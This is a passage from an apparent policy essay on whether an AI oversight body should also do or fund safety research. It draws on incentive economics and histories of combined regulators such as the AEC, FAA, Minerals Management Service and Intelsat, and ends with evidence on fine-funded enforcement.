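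The law can also change how public a good is. Buchanan observes in *Which Goods Should Be Public?* that hunting land is open to many users if its owners cannot prosecute poachers, and much closer to private if they can. Similarly, a duty to publish could make a public good of a testing method that trade secrecy would otherwise keep as one company's private advantage. A legislature might get some safety research more cheaply by changing these rules than by paying for new research.

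Despite Hirshleifer's result, governments still need to worry about the weakest-link items if some developers doubt the danger or cannot afford good security. Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties, as Anomaly recounts it, suggests an approach. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer introduced trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, and more than 150 others could benefit without contributing.

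Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, partly because the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Cost may matter for AI too, since a rule that requires expensive verification will be harder to agree on than one that requires a cheap device. Research that lowers the cost of obeying a safety rule could then improve compliance as much as stronger penalties would.

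### Who pays, who chooses and who does the work

In *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, Buchanan insists that showing something is a public good does not show that a government department should produce it. He argues that one must compare what public and voluntary supply would actually achieve, including the faults of each. Any arrangement has to settle how much to produce, how to cover the costs, and how to distribute the benefits. Different people can do these jobs, and someone else can carry out the research.

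The government could charge the six developers, ask a panel of scientists to choose the projects, hire universities to do the work, and publish the results. Or the overseeing body could do all of this itself. Four arrangements are worth comparing.

Research inside the body makes sense when the work requires confidential information. Inspectors may already be allowed to see a developer's model, and they can keep their tests confidential and use a new method as soon as it works. But the body would be judging its own inventions. If a test it had developed turned out to be poor, the people best placed to notice would have careers that depended on it. Research would also compete with urgent inspections for the same staff.

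With grants, the body pays other people to do the research. This suits best-shot problems, because several teams can try different approaches and everyone can use the one that succeeds. The British government's AI Security Institute already makes research grants. Officials still need enough expertise to tell good proposals from merely fashionable ones, and recipients may hesitate to criticise the body that funds them. University teams may also struggle to get access to the newest models.

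A separate research body, with its own budget and leaders, could publish evidence that the inspectorate's tests were inadequate without asking the inspectorate's permission. But it would need its own access to models, by contract or by law, and it might drift towards questions that interest scientists and away from the ones inspectors need to answer.

The last arrangement requires developers to do the research themselves. Their researchers work most closely with the models, and the companies that create the risk bear the cost. But a company could relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and only a skilled regulator would notice. The requirement can also waste a lot of money. If each of the six companies had to develop the testing method separately, they would spend $600 million for a total benefit of $180 million. Requiring them to share the results or contribute to a common project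 would avoid most of that waste.

The items in the table need different arrangements. A duty to report works for incidents, and several competing grants work for new alignment methods. Secret tests belong with the people who will use them. It is harder to decide how much research the inspectors themselves should do.

### Whether inspectors should also be researchers

One reason for the inspectorate to do its own research is to build its inspectors' skill. Frontier AI has few settled rules, so inspectors must be able to judge developers' claims for themselves, and people who have designed tests are more likely to spot a weak test.

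Doing safety research could also help the body recruit able scientists, who may refuse a job that consists only of checking other people's paperwork. Those who accept such a job may fall behind in their field. American officials who planned the international control of atomic energy in 1946 also argued that whoever enforced it would need to do research.

The argument against comes from the economics of incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. In the main version of their model, the strain on the worker depends on total effort, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. The employer looks for the pay scheme that makes the following as large as possible, given that the worker will respond to the scheme in his own interest:

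B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

Here t is the list of efforts, B(t) is what they are worth to the employer, and C(t) is what they cost the worker. The last term is the cost of making pay uncertain, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the strength of the rewards attached to each measure (α), and the errors in those measures (Σ).

If nobody can measure a task accurately, a strong reward for it mostly rewards luck. But if a job has two tasks and the employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure, the worker will neglect the other. The best choice may therefore be a fixed wage, even when good measures exist for part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

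An AI inspectorate could have a similar problem. A legislature can count inspections, missed deadlines and fines, but it can't easily measure the value of research that may take five years to prove useful. A director who needs to defend the budget each year would move staff from research to inspections. But if the body's scientists won promotion by publishing papers, which are just as easy to count, they might inspect less carefully.

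Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to make each task one person's responsibility, giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important.

This theory concerns workers whose pay can depend on results, whereas most public officials draw a salary. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) study a case closer to that of an AI regulator, in which officials work hard because success helps their careers. They find that officials with several missions have weaker incentives than specialised ones, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. For instance, if an AI body has a poor inspection record, legislators may not be able to tell whether its director is incompetent or spent the year on research. They also predict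 that agencies with several missions will receive less autonomy, which is a concern for anyone who wants a broad AI body to be independent of politicians.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) discuss too little time and conflicting duties as separate problems. If inspectors have no time for research, the body can hire more people, but extra staff will not help if success at one task gives officials a reason to do another badly. For example, if the body pays a developer to build a safer model and later has to decide whether that model is safe enough to release, a refusal would make its own grant look like a waste of money.

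*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that agencies perform worse when they have to balance several programmes, partly because their staff are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people. Staff are also less certain how their work serves the organisation's goals. This supports the concern about contradictory duties, but the harm depends on how the duties interact, so an additional task is not necessarily damaging.

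For an AI oversight body, the conflict of interest depends on who receives the money. A grant to a developer would have inspectors supporting a company they must also restrain, which is the relationship the study warns about. A grant to a university laboratory that builds no frontier models creates much less conflict, and designing tests creates even less because it supports nobody the body has to police.

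The argument from measurement is also a weaker case for simply separating policing from research than it first seems. Checking whether a company filed its reports is easy to measure, but judging whether inspectors would have caught a well-hidden danger is about as hard as judging research. If Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule applies to public bodies, routine compliance checks would belong in one unit, and difficult evaluations would belong in another with the research that improves them. Both units could be part of the same inspectorate. Long-term alignment research, which inspectors don't need for their daily work, could go elsewhere.

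A separate research body with technical skill could also occasionally repeat the inspectorate's tests, which would give legislators some evidence of whether the inspectors were good at their jobs. A country with one AI inspectorate has no other to compare it with, and *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1994) lists the lack of comparison among the reasons incentives are hard to design in the public sector.

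### The AI Safety Project and a "CERN for AI"

The best-known model for a separate research body is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share the cost of very large machines. But a "CERN for AI" could mean several things. LAION's proposed facility would give researchers a lot of computing power. Another version is a joint project to build frontier systems. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would focus on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

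Ho and colleagues model the Safety Project on CERN and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. It would have a large amount of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit top researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be an organisation of governments. Ho and colleagues expect the first members to be those already concerned about the risks, such as the American and British governments, some AI companies and civil society groups. In the long run they want a broad membership so that developers around the world recognise the results and use them.

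They also suggest a way to reduce free riding. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could own its commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply. A country that refused to pay would still benefit from the safety findings (a public good) but not from members' access to the inventions (a club good). This gives countries a reason to join, although it might tempt the project's managers to favour research that produces saleable inventions.

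One of the two weaknesses Ho and colleagues identify is that the project could draw safety researchers away from developers. Researchers may need to work near the people who build a model in order to understand it, and companies need safety experts of their own. In 2023 the paper described such experts as very scarce. When experts are scarce, a large new budget may mostly raise salaries and move people between employers, so the amount of research will grow by less than the spending.

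They propose that company researchers could hold dual appointments or advise the project part-time, which would keep expertise inside the companies. But Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure, as safety research is. A scientist paid by both the project and a developer might steer towards questions that help the developer, and the project's managers would struggle to notice.

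The other weakness is access to models. Researchers who can examine a model closely might copy its weights, use its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to build a similar one. Developers would want to protect their most valuable property, and a leak could also spread a dangerous system. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, separating sensitive information and controlling what each researcher can access.

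Different kinds of safety research need different levels of access to models. Scientists can develop many tests through an API, without seeing the model's weights. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but they may be able to use older, less sensitive models. Older models are useful for this only if they have the same dangerous behaviour as the new ones. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Safety Project would be the best way to advance the research.

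CERN builds its own machines, so it does not depend on competing companies for access to them. An AI project that could not get access to companies' models might build its own, but it would then need far more money and chips, and it would become one more organisation with a frontier system to protect. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to give approved researchers access for specified studies, with the inspectorate enforcing the requirement. The laboratory could then remain separate from the inspectorate and would not need the power to punish anyone.

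## Case histories of bodies that combined policing with other work

Governments have often asked one body both to police a technology and to promote it, earn money from it or build it. The United States had regulators of this kind for nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and politicians later changed all three. American officials went further in 1946, when they proposed a world authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. In 1964 a group of countries also founded Intelsat to own and run communications satellites.

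### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

After the Second World War, the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson brought in a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their work produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants had two aims from the start, because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the United States had already committed itself to seeking arrangements that would prevent the destructive use of atomic energy and promote its use for the benefit of society.

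The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, own the plants that turned it into bomb material, and do research as well as inspections. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs require many of the same early steps. The report argued that if countries ran these plants themselves and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. Each government would also want to stay as close to a bomb as the rules allowed, in case a rival broke its promise.

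Under the plan, only the authority could lawfully carry out these steps, so any national enrichment plant an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants across several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alarm other countries without gaining a decisive lead. Miotti's proposal for a single advanced AI facility would likewise make any other large training run a violation in itself.

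Acheson's committee endorsed the argument in its covering letter. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee thought that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security. But it also liked that the authority, though its powers would be very broad, would take over only the small part of the field that threatened international security and leave other research to countries and private groups.

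Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch had added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also objected to foreign inspection and expected America's friends to outvote it. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent.

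No official inquiry examined the failure, and historians disagree about whether Stalin, who had his own bomb programme, would have accepted any version of the plan. The negotiations never tested the consultants' claim that policing alone would fail, because the two governments could not agree on who should give up power first. The broad design made agreement on this harder. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the United States would have to share its knowledge and, to some extent, its plants, and would lose nearly all of its advantage within some years. A leading AI power that joined a body of this kind would have to make a similar sacrifice, and its rivals would have to trust it until the handover was complete.

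### The IAEA's two duties

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much less power than the authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the world's uranium and enrichment plants. Under its statute, the agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, wording that Nindler borrowed for AI. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve a military purpose.

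Governments had the IAEA both promote peaceful nuclear technology and inspect its use as part of a bargain, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later made more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons would accept inspections and give up the right to build bombs in exchange for access to peaceful technology. The risk is that people who learn to run reactors also learn some of what they need to make weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though under a deal between governments rather than an IAEA project.

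The agency's worst failure came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on nuclear weapons, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency and its members mostly blamed the limits on inspectors' rights, which let them check the nuclear material Iraq declared but gave them little power to look for anything else. Member states responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that sign it, but they left the agency's promotional duty in place.

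This is the best example of a combined body that its members repaired without splitting it. People also often cite it as evidence that countries will accept inspection if they get something in return, which would count against a narrow international AI agency. That is plausible, but countries also had other reasons to join, including pressure from the great powers and fear of their neighbours' weapons. Governments never offered a treaty with inspections but no technical help, so nobody knows how many countries would have signed one.

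### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb programme in 1947. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging and licensing the new industry. The government held most of the expertise at the time, much of it secret, so no other organisation was an obvious candidate to judge whether a reactor was safe.

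During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly accused the AEC of doing too little to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral thesis on regulators with more than one purpose, recounts how this criticism led to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Congress gave the policing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the development work to the Energy Research and Development Administration. It was responding to the long-running complaint about the AEC's two roles rather than to any single disaster, and after the oil crisis of 1973 it also wanted one agency to lead energy research.

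The 1974 law gave the NRC its own office of regulatory research and assigned the large national laboratories to the development agency. Congress thus separated promotion from policing but treated research that helped the regulator check companies' claims as part of policing. An AI inspectorate would follow a similar division if it designed its own tests and left most other research to others.

In March 1979, about four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission blamed mistakes by the plant's operators, poor training, confusing procedures and failures by the companies involved. It also sharply criticized the NRC for paying too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to the safety of those already running, and found that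 some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived the split.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which separation did not solve the problem. Much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory branch, and the new agency inherited its rules and habits. One accident does not show that the split was useless, because the AEC might have done worse. But a change in an agency's legal purpose may take years to affect how its officials work. Legislators can also change their minds, as Congress did in 2024 when it told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy.

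### The Federal Aviation Administration

Amodei's model for an AI regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also began with two duties. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces them to a 1958 law that told the agency to regulate air commerce to promote both its development and its safety, and to encourage civil aviation. The two goals seemed to support each other, because air travel was a young industry and people would not fly if they thought it was dangerous.

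Even apart from its duty to promote the industry, the FAA has had a broad role. It still runs air traffic control, pays for airport improvements and funds research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025).

In May 1996, a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too eager to help a fast-growing airline. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed a maintenance contractor for mishandling oxygen generators, the airline for failing to supervise the contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire started.

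By then Congress had already changed the FAA's duties in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. The law kept the agency's duty to encourage aviation, though people often remember it as the end of the dual mandate. The House wanted to make safety the highest priority and delete the language on promotion, while the Senate wanted the agency to encourage safety in addition to the development of aviation. The final law used the House's text in one section and the Senate's in another. Congress's negotiators wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and that the new wording was meant to address "public perceptions" of a conflict.

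From February 2009 until a collision over Washington in January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed large numbers of people, even though the FAA was still running air traffic control and funding airports. Better aircraft, better training and the airlines' own safety programmes contributed to this record, so the FAA's structure isn't the only reason for it. But the record does show that a body with several jobs can oversee a very safe industry.

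Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the model and had delegated much of the technical work to Boeing's own employees. An investigation by the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's design assumptions and concealment, as well as the FAA's weak oversight. Safety had been the agency's highest legal priority for more than 20 years, but it had too little independent knowledge of the aircraft, and changing its legal priorities could not provide that knowledge.

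### The Minerals Management Service

#### An agency built to repair an earlier separation

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the most frequently cited case against combined regulators. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and policed the safety of the drilling. Accounts of its failure seldom mention that the Interior Department created it to fix problems caused partly by dividing work among separate agencies.

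Before 1982, two agencies shared responsibility for offshore oil, and Carrigan finds that they coordinated leasing and safety poorly. One of them, the US Geological Survey, was a scientific organisation that also collected the revenue, and it did this badly. Brian of the Project on Government Oversight told Congress in 2010 that revenue collection had been a "buried mission" there. An independent panel, the Linowes Commission, concluded that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year because companies underpaid or removed oil without reporting it. The interior secretary, James Watt, therefore created a new agency with two main divisions, one for offshore energy and the other for revenue.

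#### What happened, and whom the inquiries blamed

By the late 2000s the agency had a reputation for being too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees in a revenue programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had slept with industry contacts. A second investigation found that staff at an inspection office in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events, mostly before 2007. One of them explained that "almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies", and that some had been friends with company staff all their lives.

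On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The well then released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over about three months. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced within a month that he would break up the Minerals Management Service because its three missions conflicted. The department moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

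Salazar chose this remedy before the main investigation, by President Obama's National Commission on the spill, published its recommendations in *Deep Water* in January 2011. The commission told the House Natural Resources Committee that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate causes of the blowout. It also blamed the government. The MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the beginning, according to a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, and it lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate rules.

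According to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation, the agency's funding also stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. Even inspectors with no second duty would have struggled to supervise a much larger and more difficult industry on the same budget.

The scandals seem to have mattered less. According to a passage reproduced by the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout. The worst misconduct took place in the revenue division, which did not inspect rigs. Public anger over it may still have made the case for a split look stronger than it looked from the evidence about the accident.

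#### Which conflict mattered

The commission's two chairmen believed that the conflict was real and that the government had consistently put revenue before safety. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that they also thought the first stage of the reorganisation was too timid, because all the new divisions still answered to the same senior official. The same objection applies to an AI inspectorate and an AI promotion office under one minister, who can tell the inspectors to go easier even if the two offices have separate names and budgets.

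Carrigan disagrees about revenue. He finds that the MMS's revenue and safety divisions worked largely apart, as the agency's founders had designed them to, and that this separation made necessary coordination harder. Most of the agency's recorded problems before the spill were in revenue collection. The earlier reform proposals he describes in *Reform in Real Time* would have combined more of the government's minerals work to improve revenue collection.

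He is more critical of the decision to put leasing and safety in the same division, which let officials favour oil production over protection when voters and politicians wanted more oil. However, he emphasises that the pressure came from politics, and that the agency's structure mainly made it easier to act on. If he is right, a future government that badly wants fast AI development could weaken a separate AI inspectorate too, although it might have to do so more openly.

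#### The reunion of 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite offshore leasing and safety regulation in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, promised that the merger would improve coordination without weakening safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The offshore industry's trade association said that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays, while an environmental group called the merger a handout to oil companies.

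Senior Democrats asked for an investigation of the offshore agency reorganization in early July (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*), but the Interior Department completed the merger days later (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

Revenue collection will stay in its own office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026). On Carrigan's analysis, the government is keeping the wrong separation, because splitting off revenue collection did little for safety, while he has more reason to think that separating leasing from policing was useful. The merger also comes at an awkward time. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026), so the combined agency will have to lease more of the seabed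 while it polices the companies that drill there.

### Intelsat

Intelsat mainly operated a satellite network, so it is the best precedent among the five for a body that runs shared infrastructure. In the early 1960s, the United States led the world in communications satellites but was losing the rest of the space race to the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the government could have let AT&T, the country's dominant telephone company, build a system for the profitable traffic between rich countries, but wanted one that would also reach the developing world and spread American influence there.

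Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other nations on a global satellite system. In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that established Intelsat. Members invested money and paid for the satellite service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to inventions developed for the system. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

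Votes depended on each country's expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If a dispute about matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

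Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence and had accepted this in exchange for a quick deal and control over the early technical choices.

Intelsat lost its near-monopoly to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries had less reason to support it once they could buy cheaper services elsewhere, and the end of the Cold War removed the American motive for winning over poorer countries. Its members privatised it in 2001. There was no disaster, and no official inquiry assigned blame.

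Intelsat had one duty that resembled policing. The interim agreements ruled out regional rivals. Under the permanent agreements, a member that wanted to set up a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, partly about whether the new system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Intelsat was therefore assessing its own competitors, although its findings were only recommendations. A joint AI project with the power to license outside developers would have the same conflict of interest and much more power over its competitors.

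Forethought concludes that governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that weighted votes can satisfy both a dominant country and its allies. The history supports both claims, at least for satellites. Forethought also acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in important ways. AI has much greater military uses, which makes countries less willing to share it, and private companies rather than governments now lead its development. The United States also depends on Dutch and Taiwanese firms for the most advanced chips, which gives its allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964.

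The planned handover is the most doubtful part of the analogy. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate was believable. If an AI project's lead grew instead, the leading country would have less reason to accept a smaller vote. Intelsat also could not have overpowered its members, and they could leave for a competitor's satellites or cables. Those alternatives limited its power more than its voting rules did, and members of a project that held the only advanced AI system would not have them.

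### Whether splitting agencies improves safety

The best statistical evidence comes from Carrigan's thesis, which compares 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme on how well it achieved its goals. Carrigan combined these scores into one for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

| Agency's work | Number of agencies | Average score (out of 100) |
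|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Other work only | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the rest, and the gap was about 9.5 points after adjusting for each agency's funding and political leanings. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap of at least 9 points would appear only about 2% of the time.

Inside the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes 48.2, so both kinds of work did about equally badly. The usual explanation, that officials neglect regulation in favour of their other task, fits these scores less well than the idea that combined agencies are harder to run. This counts against giving an AI inspectorate unrelated jobs, even ones that would not tempt it to be lenient.

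The balance between tasks may also matter. Carrigan fitted a curve relating an agency's score to the share of its funds spent on regulation, and the score is lowest when that share is about 39%. An inspectorate that spent a tenth of its budget on research would be far from that point, although the estimate is imprecise and comes from agencies that do very different kinds of work.

These figures cannot show that splitting an agency would raise its score. Governments may combine tasks when the problem is already difficult, and that difficulty would then explain the poor results. The scores also measure whether programmes met their stated goals, and a lax regulator could meet modest goals without preventing many accidents. Carrigan concludes that a combined agency can sometimes be better than two separate ones, because tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination.

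Congress accepted a similar argument for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, after the 2008 financial crisis. Critics said that the Fed's work on interest rates had distracted it from supervising banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that supervision gave the Fed knowledge it needed for its other work. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed and moved consumer protection, which the Fed had neglected, to a new bureau with its own head.

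After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, Japan instead took responsibility for nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator had been part of that ministry, and critics accused it of colluding with the power companies. Both reforms followed a crisis, and both governments had to act without good evidence on which structure would work better.

### What five cases cannot prove

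These five cases are a biased sample, because the AEC and the MMS are famous for failing and hardly anyone studies combined agencies that work well. In every case, other things also changed along with the agency's structure. The Interior Department, for example, tightened its drilling rules after 2010, so a safer decade would not show which reform caused the improvement.

Rare disasters are also a poor measure of success. The MMS existed for 28 years and had one spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. If such spills happened at random, once every 28 years on average, and the breakup made no difference, there would still be about a 59% chance of no such spill in the 15 years between the opening of the new safety bureau and the merger. A clean record over that period is therefore weak evidence for separation, and another 15 clean years would be equally weak evidence for the new combined agency.

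Inquiries into Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX all criticised the regulators' competence or attention as well as the companies. Two of these regulators had mixed duties, and Congress had deliberately separated the third from promoting its industry. A legislature that wants a capable AI inspectorate would need to address budgets, staff and access to information whichever mandate it chose.

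AI would make these problems harder, partly because it develops so quickly. Congress separated the AEC's two civilian roles 20 years after assigning them, and even the hurried breakup of the MMS took about 17 months. Leading AI companies can release several new models in that time. A flawed mandate could therefore do much of its damage before a legislature corrects it, which strengthens the case for separating promotion from policing at the start and scheduling an early review.

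Another difference is that there are few frontier developers. The MMS dealt with many oil companies and could shut down one rig without stopping the industry. An AI body with a duty to promote frontier development would be promoting a handful of firms, and it could miss its targets if it blocked one important model. Its inspectors would also have few other potential employers in their field, so they might hesitate to offend the firms they inspect.

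The difference most relevant to research is expertise. In 1946 the American government knew more about nuclear weapons than any company did. AI companies now have much of the best knowledge of their own systems, so an AI inspectorate would be closer to the position of the FAA with Boeing or the MMS with deepwater drilling. Separating the inspectorate from the body that promotes AI would remove one conflict of interest, but if legislators assigned all the researchers to the promoting body, the inspectors would depend more on the companies. The 1974 nuclear law avoided this by giving the regulator its own research office.

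## Measured effects of letting enforcers and regulators live on fees and fines

The Minerals Management Service collected money from the companies it policed, but so much else went wrong there that no one can tell from its history how much the money mattered. Economists have better data on American police forces, which write many tickets, and on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has reviewed hundreds of new drugs since companies began paying for the reviews.

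### Why a body might raise more than it needs

The theory comes from *The Power to Tax* (1980), by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. They model a government as a monopolist that collects as much revenue as the constitution allows, whatever its services cost. In their account, this emerges from the dealings of many officials, none of whom needs to plan it or have revenue as a goal. Critics found the model implausible, but Brennan and Buchanan defend it as insurance, since people who choose a constitution may want protection against the worst government they could get.

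Their mathematics shows why the choice of what to tax matters. Suppose a tax at rate t shrinks the activity it falls on from Y₀ to Y₀(1 − ηt), where η measures how readily people give the activity up. Revenue is then

R = tY₀(1 − ηt).

Revenue peaks at a rate of t = 1/(2η), where the government collects Y₀/(4η). In a hypothetical case where AI developers have sales (Y₀) of $135 billion and η is 2, a body free to choose its own rate would collect the most at 25%, about $16.9 billion a year. An inspectorate might need less than a hundredth of that.

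Most economists prefer a broad tax base because it raises a given sum with less distortion. Brennan and Buchanan reply that the sum isn't fixed. A narrow base can protect people, because the government has to restrain itself if they can switch to something untaxed. A rule that everyone pays the same rate also helps, because it stops the government from charging each payer the most that payer would bear.

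They also argue for a particular kind of earmarking. A king who keeps whatever he doesn't spend on public services would provide none if his revenue didn't depend on them. But if he may tax only cars and petrol, he would have to build roads, because few people would buy cars without roads. He would keep building until another dollar spent on roads brought in only one more dollar of tax.

Relying on fees works less well for a regulator than for a road builder. A levy on AI sales gives an AI body some reason to test models properly, since customers may buy more from developers they trust. But the body also loses revenue whenever it blocks a product. Fines are a worse source of income, because a regulator that prevented every violation would collect nothing.

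A more general objection to earmarking, raised by the Mercatus Center, is that a legislature can use an earmarked dollar to replace one it would have spent anyway, which leaves total spending on the task unchanged.

Brennan and Buchanan also concede that limits on revenue do little to limit regulation. A government can reduce air pollution by paying companies to pollute less, or it can forbid the pollution at far less cost to the treasury. An AI body with a tiny budget could likewise order a developer to shut down a product worth billions, so a cap on its income can't replace limits on its power to forbid.

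### Traffic tickets

Most American counties don't depend heavily on fines. Makowsky and Graham (2021) report that in 2012, fines and forfeitures equalled 7.4% of spending on police and courts in the middle fifth of the counties that reported figures, and about half of that spending in the top 5% of counties.

*Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) compared the number of traffic tickets in North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003 with the change in local revenue the year before. A fall of one percentage point in revenue led to about 0.32 percentage points more tickets the next year, according to a passage quoted in Live Science's *Recession Could Spur Traffic Citations*. The published abstract gives the effect as an elasticity, in which a 10% change in negative revenue growth goes with a 6.4% rise in the growth rate of tickets.

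The number of tickets did not fall back when the county's revenue recovered. Any change a recession might cause in how people drive would not easily explain this. The pattern looks more like the behavior of the government Brennan and Buchanan describe, which keeps a source of money once it has found one.

This effect appears in North Carolina even though the state's constitution gives the proceeds of fines to public schools in the county. According to the newsletter NC Rabbit Hole, more than 700 American towns get over 10% of their budgets from traffic fines and fees, and none is in North Carolina. Sending the money to someone else may prevent the worst speed traps. But counties help pay for schools, so a county short of money can still gain from extra tickets. A rule that sends an AI body's fines to the treasury would have a similar weakness if the treasury rewarded the body for bringing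 them in.

Data on traffic stops in 350 Massachusetts municipalities show a similar pattern. Police in towns with less property tax revenue were more likely to fine drivers and imposed larger fines, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of *Political Economy at Any Speed*. *Political Economy at Any Speed* also examines whether officers consider if a driver votes locally or is likely to contest the fine. An AI body funded by fines might be similarly tempted to pursue foreign developers and small companies before a large domestic company with good lawyers.

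### Seized property

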